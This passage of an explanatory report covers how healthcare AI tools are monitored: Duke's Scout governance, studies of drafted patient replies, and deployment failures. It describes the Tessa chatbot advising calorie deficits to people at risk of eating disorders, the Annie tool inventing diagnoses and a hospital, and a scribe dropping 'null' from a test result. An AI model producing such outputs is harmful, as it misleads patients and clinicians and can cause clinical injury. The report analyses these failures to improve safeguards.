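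Surveys can also miss harmed users, who may leave before anyone asks them. Suppose 950 people would rate a chatbot 4.5 out of 5, and 50 whom it has harmed would rate it 1. If everyone answers, the average is about 4.3. If 40 of the harmed users have already left, the average rises to almost 4.5. Even when nobody leaves, the average barely reveals the harm, so a service should read its lowest ratings one by one and contact people who suddenly stop using it.

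### Monitoring at Duke

Duke University Health System in North Carolina has published a detailed account of how it monitors Scout, a tool that runs on OpenAI's language models. Clinicians use Scout to search and summarise a patient's record, and it cites a source for each claim so that they can check it. Scout is mainly for staff, and under 1% of its tasks were requests for a message to a patient or other outside reader. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks from September 2025 to August 2026.

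Clinicians can save an instruction for repeated use, and Duke logs each use with the response, the citations and any feedback. If somebody discovers a fault, staff can look up who may have received a wrong answer. This is an advantage over a paper incident report, which usually concerns one patient. Duke also requires training. As use grew, informal error reports became too slow to sort, so Duke added a reporting form inside the software.

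The paper describes two defects. In April 2026, clinicians testing an instruction for writing discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses. In May, developers found that part of the search could fail partway through a task, which could in principle have let Scout answer without evidence. They moved the evidence check to just before the final answer.

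Deliberate testing led to both discoveries, although hundreds of people were already using Scout. This suggests testing should continue after release, because an ordinary user who receives a wrong but plausible dose has no reason to report it. Duke says no affected discharge summary entered a patient's chart. The dose correction applied at first only to the tested instruction and later to all users, so clinicians using their own instructions could have encountered the same fault in the meantime.

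Duke requires more checks on a saved instruction as more people use it. One person may use it without further evidence if they check every output. To share it with up to about five people, the team must test it on at least five patients and reach more than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance. If the team tests exactly five patients, all five must pass, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. For up to about 20 users, Duke requires at least 30 test runs, and 30 without a failure would lower that upper limit to 9.5%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds.

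Continuous automatic auditing starts only at the last stage, when the health system approves an instruction for general use. By August 2026, two of the 752 saved instructions had reached that stage. About four fifths of all tasks didn't use a saved instruction, so for most of Scout's work the main safeguard was still the clinician clicking on the citations.

Of the 100 users who answered a survey in May, 65 would strongly recommend Scout. But among all users with enough follow-up, only 46% were active six months after they started. Some of the others will have changed jobs or not needed it, and the survey can't show whether the rest had lost confidence in its answers. The study did not assess clinical outcomes, so it provides evidence that people adopted Scout and that the process for finding faults worked, but not that patients were safer.

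### How staff use drafted replies

Drafting replies to patient messages is among the best-documented uses of language models in routine care. The studies below took place in working health systems, and all of the drafts came from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The studies include *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) at Stanford; *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) at UC San Diego; and *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) at the University of Colorado. Some of the figures, including those for a study by Afshar and colleagues, come from the review by Hu and colleagues.

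| Study | How often staff used a draft | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Afshar and colleagues | 17.5%, later 35.8% | None listed |
| English and colleagues | 12% | Staff impressions only |
| Garcia and colleagues | 20% | No change in reading, writing or reply time |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | None listed | Longer reading, no change in reply time |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 58% | No overall saving |

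The percentages are not fully comparable. Garcia and colleagues averaged the rates of individual clinicians, which gives a clinician who answered five messages the same weight as one who answered 500. Their counts imply that staff used only about 14% of all available drafts. Use varied by job, from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among the clinical pharmacists who worked with them.

Drafts did not clearly save time, because staff had to read them. At Groningen, clinicians wrote faster when they kept much of the draft, but the extra reading took up the time they saved. The extra reading isn't necessarily bad, since careful review takes time.

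Staff often valued the drafts anyway. At Stanford, scores for workload and exhaustion fell although measured times did not. Over 90% of the nurses in the Colorado study believed that drafts improved efficiency, empathy and tone. In the study by Afshar and colleagues, better instructions to the model reduced thumbs-down ratings but did not increase use of the drafts. Users' opinions can change without a change in their behaviour, so a hospital should record both.

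These studies recorded use, time, length, edits and staff opinion, and English and colleagues also asked about risk. None of the studies measured harm to patients or counted the errors in the messages that clinicians sent.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* collected 146,681 patient messages from Stanford between October 2024 and January 2025, each with its AI draft and the final reply. A physician examined 100 of the drafts, about half of them chosen because an automatic checker had flagged them, and found errors in 57. Because of that selection, 57% isn't the error rate for all drafts. A second version of the checker, which could consult clinicians' past replies to similar messages, flagged only 36 of the 100, so it missed at least 21 of the 57 drafts with errors. This fits Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies, in which language models often agreed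 well with experts but much less reliably on some tasks than on others.

The study assessed the drafts, not the replies that patients received. A natural next step would be to take the faulty drafts that clinicians used and count how many of the errors remained in the final messages. Unlike the experiments with planted errors, this would measure how well review catches real errors during an ordinary working day.

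### Dartmouth's estimate of editing work

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth analysis, examined the work that drafts might create. Dartmouth's press release describes a patient portal that already used AI, but the researchers report that the hospital network did not allow them to use their models on live messages. They instead compared new drafts with replies that clinicians had written. Most of the 146,000 conversations were used to train models, and the test sets contained 700 messages.

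A program searched the draft for content matching each sentence in the clinician's reply. Content missing from the draft counted as something the clinician would have to add, and draft content with no match in the reply counted as something to delete. The best systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, would have reduced editing by an estimated 25% to 26%.

This result looks better when compared with a human draft. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated reduction was only 24%. Two good clinicians may answer the same message differently, and the method counts every difference as work, but a clinician might accept a reasonable reply that she wouldn't have written herself. The estimate therefore probably overstates how much editing would happen. It also doesn't measure how long the editing would take, which Dartmouth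 says future work will do.

The differences in content matter more for safety. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies but in 2% of drafts from models without special instructions or training. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of these drafts and 34% of clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could find nothing false in such a draft and still send the wrong reply. Training the models on examples with these questions raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 29%, which suggests that developers can fix much of the problem.

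### Incident reports and later outcomes

Incident reports can cover harms that no classifier was built to detect, but only if someone notices the harm, links it to the AI and reports it. The US Food and Drug Administration's main database of this kind, MAUDE, collects reports about medical devices. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the agency had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder as of May 2026. A report about a general chatbot therefore has no obvious place in MAUDE. Staff would more likely report a bad reply from a drafting tool in the hospital's own system, where they might record it as a communication error without mentioning AI.

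The same paper tried to use incident reports to find out how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. It found two matching reports for 2024, both of suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite narratives.

These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. The reports come from among millions of conversations, and most of the matching ones concern physical self-harm, lawsuits or general accounts of how chatbots behave. A conversation that made someone feel worse for a week is unlikely to appear in them. The rise from two to 12 could reflect more harm, more users or more attention from journalists. Incident reports are much more useful for identifying what kinds of harm are possible, and a service can use each one to write new test cases.

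Linking conversations to patients' later records does not require anyone to report harm. Suppose that 1% of the imaginary service's users, about 100 people, each visit an emergency department once within a week for unrelated reasons. If all five harmful conversations also led to a visit, the total would rise to 105, well within the normal weekly variation of about ten either way. Over a year, the extra 260 visits on top of 5,200 would be noticeable, but a bad flu season could also cause a noticeable rise. The service would need a comparison group, such as clinics that had not yet introduced the tool.

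Monitoring also requires access to the records. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations. If a patient follows bad advice and ends up in another hospital, the original service's records may show only that the patient stopped writing.

### Loss of skill and dependence

All of these methods work best when harm soon follows a single bad output, but professional skill can decline without any bad output. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy and did not involve a language model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on live video. It compared only examinations that doctors performed without the software, before and after its introduction.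 The share of these patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

If the software caused this fall, patients examined without it were worse off because their doctors had got used to having it. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could also have contributed. The finding also may not apply to answering letters, which takes a different skill from spotting a growth on a moving image.

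The skill that drafted replies put most at risk may be thinking of questions the draft doesn't ask. A clinician who spends a year working from drafts that rarely ask about symptoms might ask less often herself. None of the draft studies above tested this. A hospital could test it by turning drafts off for one week every few months and having colleagues grade the replies without knowing which period they came from. The grading should start before the tool is introduced, so that the hospital has a baseline.

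Dependence on a chatbot is harder to detect, because heavy use can look the same in the logs whether it helps or harms the user. Williams and colleagues argue that developers concentrate on suicide and self-harm partly because these are the most visible harms and carry the greatest legal risk. They propose monitoring the same user across many sessions, as a clinical supervisor follows a therapist's work with a patient, to detect growing reliance on the chatbot or the gradual loss of other relationships. Grow reads unusually long conversations, which would catch some of this but could easily miss someone who has ten short conversations a day.

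Tracking individual users also intrudes on their privacy, a particular concern for people who chose a chatbot because they didn't want anyone to know about their problems. A less intrusive method is to ask users every few weeks how they are sleeping, whom they have talked to and whether they have put off seeing a professional. The service should send the same questions to people who have stopped using it, since they may have recovered, found a therapist or left because the chatbot made them worse.

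## Deployments that went wrong

When a deployment fails in public, the organisations involved have to explain what they built and who was checking it. Their explanations often conflict, but they can show how a specific error got past a safeguard, which is hard to see in a trial's averages or a weekly sample of conversations. The two best-known cases, Tessa and Koko, date from 2023, and newer models have long surpassed their technology.

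### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, told staff and volunteers that it would close its helpline after about 20 years. The helpline had six paid employees and about 200 volunteers, who had taken nearly 70,000 calls in the previous year (*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*). Staff had voted to unionise, and former workers called the closure anti-union. According to Fortune (2023), NEDA blamed longer waits and the legal liability of having volunteers handle a growing number of calls. It planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot developed by the company Cass and researchers at Washington University (VentureBeat, *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023). NEDA denied that it wanted Tessa to replace the helpline completely.

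The researchers had built a chatbot that could only choose from a limited set of prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said in an NPR report published by WYSU (2023) that AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. A fixed script is a strong safeguard because experts can read every possible reply before anyone uses the chatbot. In the team's trial of more than 700 volunteers, published in 2021, the chatbot appeared to reduce the onset of eating disorders, at least in the short term.

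The script also made Tessa a poor substitute for a person. KFF Health News reports that Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, asked it some of the questions she often heard from callers and got unrelated links. A Gizmodo reporter typed "I hate my body" and received no reply.

In 2022 Cass made what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". It included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could generate new answers. None of these accounts includes the model's name.

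Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had once had an eating disorder herself, tried Tessa in May 2023 and made its answers public. Tessa had advised her to lose weight through a daily calorie deficit, which can reinforce the illness in someone who already restricts food. The AI Incident Database's *Cass* dates the incident to 29 May. NEDA took the chatbot down and told Cheddar that it had acted after learning of "off-script" language. The accounts don't identify anyone harmed by the advice, so it's unclear whether Tessa caused harm or only near misses.

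### What the trial still showed after the upgrade

The trial's evidence that the prewritten material helped people probably still applied to users who saw only that material. But nobody in the trial had received the new answers, so the trial provided no evidence about whether they were safe.

The assurance that the original chatbot wouldn't give dieting advice came mainly from its script. Even if all 700 volunteers had used Tessa and none had come to harm, the true rate of harm could still have been about one in 230. The fixed list of replies ruled out dieting advice far more firmly, provided that the experts had read it properly. That assurance was gone once the software could write its own answers. Cass would have needed new expert testing to replace it, but neither Cass's account nor NEDA's mentions any.

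The likely users were changing too. Tessa's designers had made it for people with eating disorders who never receive treatment, and Fitzsimmons-Craft said it didn't offer open-ended listening like the helpline. With the helpline gone, people who wanted to talk to somebody would have found Tessa instead. The trial would have been weak evidence for that use even if Cass had not changed the software.

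The upgrade was also hard to notice from outside. Gizmodo's reporter found Tessa much less fluent than ChatGPT, and on 31 May Fortune still repeated the designer's description of a chatbot with a limited number of replies. By Cass's account, the generative feature was already several months old by then. An organisation that relied on a quick trial or the original designers' description could therefore have believed it still had the tested version.

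NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA agreed to the change. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had made it without NEDA's awareness or approval, and NEDA said in a statement that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws replied that the change was part of NEDA's contract, according to Michigan Public (2023). Without the wording of the contract, it's impossible to tell who is right. Both could be sincere if the contract promised upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised what an upgrade might involve.

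A clearer contract would list the changes that need the buyer's approval, starting with a switch from scripted to generated replies. NEDA could also have tested the chatbot every week with a fixed set of questions. An obvious one for an eating disorder service is "How can I lose weight?", which might have revealed the problem months earlier.

### Koko and the messages drafted by GPT-3

Koko is a nonprofit that connects people on social networks who want emotional support with other users willing to give it, according to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*. In Koko's experiment, helpers could ask OpenAI's GPT-3 for a draft and then edit, send or reject it, co-founder Rob Morris told Gizmodo.

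Morris announced the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. Upcarta's *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* reproduces his thread, which describes about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that people had written on their own, and response times fell by half. The thread's figures concern usefulness and don't include the number of harmful drafts or of drafts that helpers rejected.

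A person approved every message, but this was weaker than a hospital's review of messages before sending because the reviewers were other users. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they had clinical training. Halving the response time helps people who are waiting, but it also leaves reviewers less time to read the draft.

Most of the criticism was about consent. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, reports that critics called Koko's experiment deeply unethical because people seeking counselling had not given informed consent. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) covers early objections to experimenting on people in need. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the medical ethicist Art Caplan says the experiment was a sure way to set back AI in mental health.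 Some of Koko's users were vulnerable. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* reports that Koko also alerted the administrators of online communities when a user seemed to be struggling.

Morris called the dispute a misunderstanding and regretted discussing the experiment on Twitter. InsideHook's *This Mental Health Service Used an AI Chatbot Without Telling Its Customers* reports that he said Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge, but had offered it to helpers as a tool. He told Gizmodo that Koko explained this when people joined, and that each AI-assisted message carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He also argued that people had consented, and that Koko didn't need their specific consent because they had accepted the standard user agreement.

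Morris's later account is hard to reconcile with his original thread, where he wrote that the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. If every message already carried a label, it isn't clear what they had left to learn. Perhaps many recipients overlooked the label or didn't know what "Koko Bot" was, in which case the label had not informed them. Or Morris may have overstated their surprise in a short post.

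A label disclosing the use of AI doesn't amount to consent, even if everyone reads it, because people see it only after the message has arrived and consent requires a choice beforehand. Koko could have let people choose between a quick reply written with AI and a slower one written by another person alone. Some people, such as those seeking support in the middle of the night, might well have preferred the quick reply.

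The other objection was about authenticity. Relevant quotes Morris as writing, "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty." Part of the value of a message from a peer is that another person took the time to write it. A reviewer can check that a draft is kind and contains no bad advice, but approving it takes less effort than the recipient imagines. The objection isn't decisive, because a helper who cares but struggles for words may express herself better with a draft. Disclosure matters here because the objection depends on what the recipient believes about the message, and reviewing the content can't settle that.

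Koko soon ended the experiment. The accounts include no reports of injury. People objected even though a human had approved every message, which adds to the doubts about rules, such as California's AB 3030, that let human review replace disclosure.

### A corrected summary that nobody saved

In 2025 an error entered an NHS patient's record even though the reviewer had spotted it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests codes and summaries for documents arriving at a family doctor's practice. The stated safeguard is that a person reviews every document before anyone files it or acts on it. Nolan does not name the underlying model.

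The patient, a healthy man in his mid-20s, had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary in his record described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs and doses. It gave the hospital as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

An NHS representative said that a staff member who summarised records had noticed the mistake and started correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The patient then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and he and the nurse found the AI-generated summaries in his record. This was a near miss, because a doctor might later have relied on them when prescribing or assessing chest pain.

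The weakness was that the software let someone file the uncorrected text after the reviewer had corrected it. It could have discarded the original as soon as the reviewer changed it, or asked for confirmation before saving a version that lacked the corrections. Training against automation bias wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer didn't trust the draft.

The NHS representative called the case a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The second view seems more useful for preventing errors. If a group of practices handled 50,000 documents a year, 5% of the summaries needed correcting, and staff saved the wrong version once in every 100 corrections, they would file 25 uncorrected summaries a year. Halving the number of bad summaries would reduce that to about 12, even if staff were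 just as easily distracted.

Nolan does not report that Annie was withdrawn or changed after the incident, and Anima Health did not answer questions. The tool was registered as a Class I, or low-risk, device. Under UK rules, software whose output informs decisions about care may need the stricter Class IIa registration, which the company was already seeking.

### One missing word

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a 2026 case in which an AI scribe dropped the word "null" from a woman's test result. The result had read "null demyelination", meaning that she did not have demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The woman, an NHS health professional, questioned the record, and the hospital corrected it. She described the experience as very traumatising.

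The safeguard was again a human check. NHS England requires anyone who uses a scribe to check its notes before adding them to a record, and holds them responsible for the record's accuracy. An invented hospital in Health City looks wrong to almost any reader, but "demyelination" is an ordinary word in a note about a brain scan. A clinician would probably have caught the error only by comparing the note with the original result, which takes longer than reading the note alone.

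Healthwatch England, a statutory patient watchdog, began researching AI scribes as a whole because patients had told its local branches about errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and intended its findings to inform a national commission on AI regulation. The hospital's only reported response, by contrast, was to correct one record.

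### Products withdrawn without a reported injury

The organisations that paused or closed a product had not reported any injuries from it. Futurism's *Researchers Press Pause on AI Therapy Bot After Reports of AI Psychosis* describes how the Vitiligo Research Foundation, a nonprofit for people with a condition that makes patches of skin lose their colour, stopped the release of a therapy chatbot in August 2025. The foundation had planned to add the chatbot to its question-and-answer service. In test runs, the chatbot gave odd replies and unhelpful reassurance, and sometimes confirmed misconceptions. News reports of delusions among users of other chatbots added to the foundation's concern.

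The testing was effective because the foundation found the faults before it offered the chatbot to patients as a therapist. In its announcement, the foundation didn't report how many conversations it tested or how common the bad replies were. It will reconsider when the underlying models are "safer", but it gave no measure of safety, so it could end the pause at any time.

Yara AI had already released a chatbot developed with insights from mental health experts. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the company found the technology poor at tracking how a user changed over time. This made it hard to tell whether the chatbot was still the right level of support, which is essential for deciding when to escalate. A user might start with ordinary work stress and be in serious danger two months later. Co-founder Joe Braidwood concluded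 that AI becomes dangerous when someone in crisis turns to it.

Yara closed partly over safety, but Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy had also made it harder to raise money, so the closure can't show how dangerous the product was. According to slides from the Society for Digital Mental Health, Slingshot AI withdrew its chatbot Ash from the UK in January 2026, six months after introducing it there, only because the company was unsure how regulators would classify it. Withdrawals are therefore a poor guide to harm, and the lack of a reported withdrawal after the errors in NHS records is also poor evidence of safety.

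### What the failures have in common

With both Tessa and Annie, experts or staff had checked one version and people received another. Cass added generated answers to Tessa, which researchers had tested without them, and the reviewer at the NHS practice using Annie corrected a summary but filed the original. An organisation can guard against both errors by recording which version somebody approved and having the software block any other. For a chatbot, the record should cover the model, its instructions and any new feature. After a major change, the system should go back to an earlier stage of its release plan.

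Responsibility was also unclear, or lay mostly with the last person to check the output. NEDA and Cass understood their agreement differently. In the NHS cases, the rules made staff responsible for catching the software's errors, which gives staff a reason to read the drafts carefully but gives the supplier less reason to improve them. Responsibility is also unresolved in Utah's prescription pilot, where Michelle Mello considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients, according to TechTarget. Responsibility is much easier to settle before launch than after an injury, when each party has a reason to blame the other.

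People outside the organisation noticed Tessa's advice and the missing "null", and a patient and a nurse found Annie's false diagnoses after the practice had filed them. This is a good reason to give users an easy way to report problems and to let patients read their records. But these safeguards are unreliable because they depend on people recognising the errors. The woman with the wrong diagnosis had professional knowledge, and the NHS employee who spoke to Nolan pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might never know something was wrong.

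### Why the cases give no rates

Case reports like these show how a safeguard can fail but not how often, partly because many errors are never discovered. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) make this point about older health software in *The NHS's digital blind spot*. A fault in England's breast screening system affected 122,000 women, but they note that other failures, such as a 2018 error that forced staff to review thousands of documents by hand, may have caused undetected harm.

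The number of press reports also isn't a measure of how many incidents occurred. The AI Incident Database holds 46 reports about Tessa and four about Koko, but each set concerns a single incident.

Safeguards that work are seldom reported, because a corrected draft is rarely news. The vitiligo chatbot is an exception only because the foundation announced its decision. This selective reporting may partly explain why users seem to notice problems before staff do. If a hospital's AI produced 100 wrong summaries, reviewers corrected 95 and patients noticed four of the rest, the public would hear about four errors at most, all found by patients. A second hospital with five wrong summaries and no effective review could produce the same four stories. Readers could tell the two hospitals apart only if they knew how many summaries the reviewers had read and how many they had corrected.
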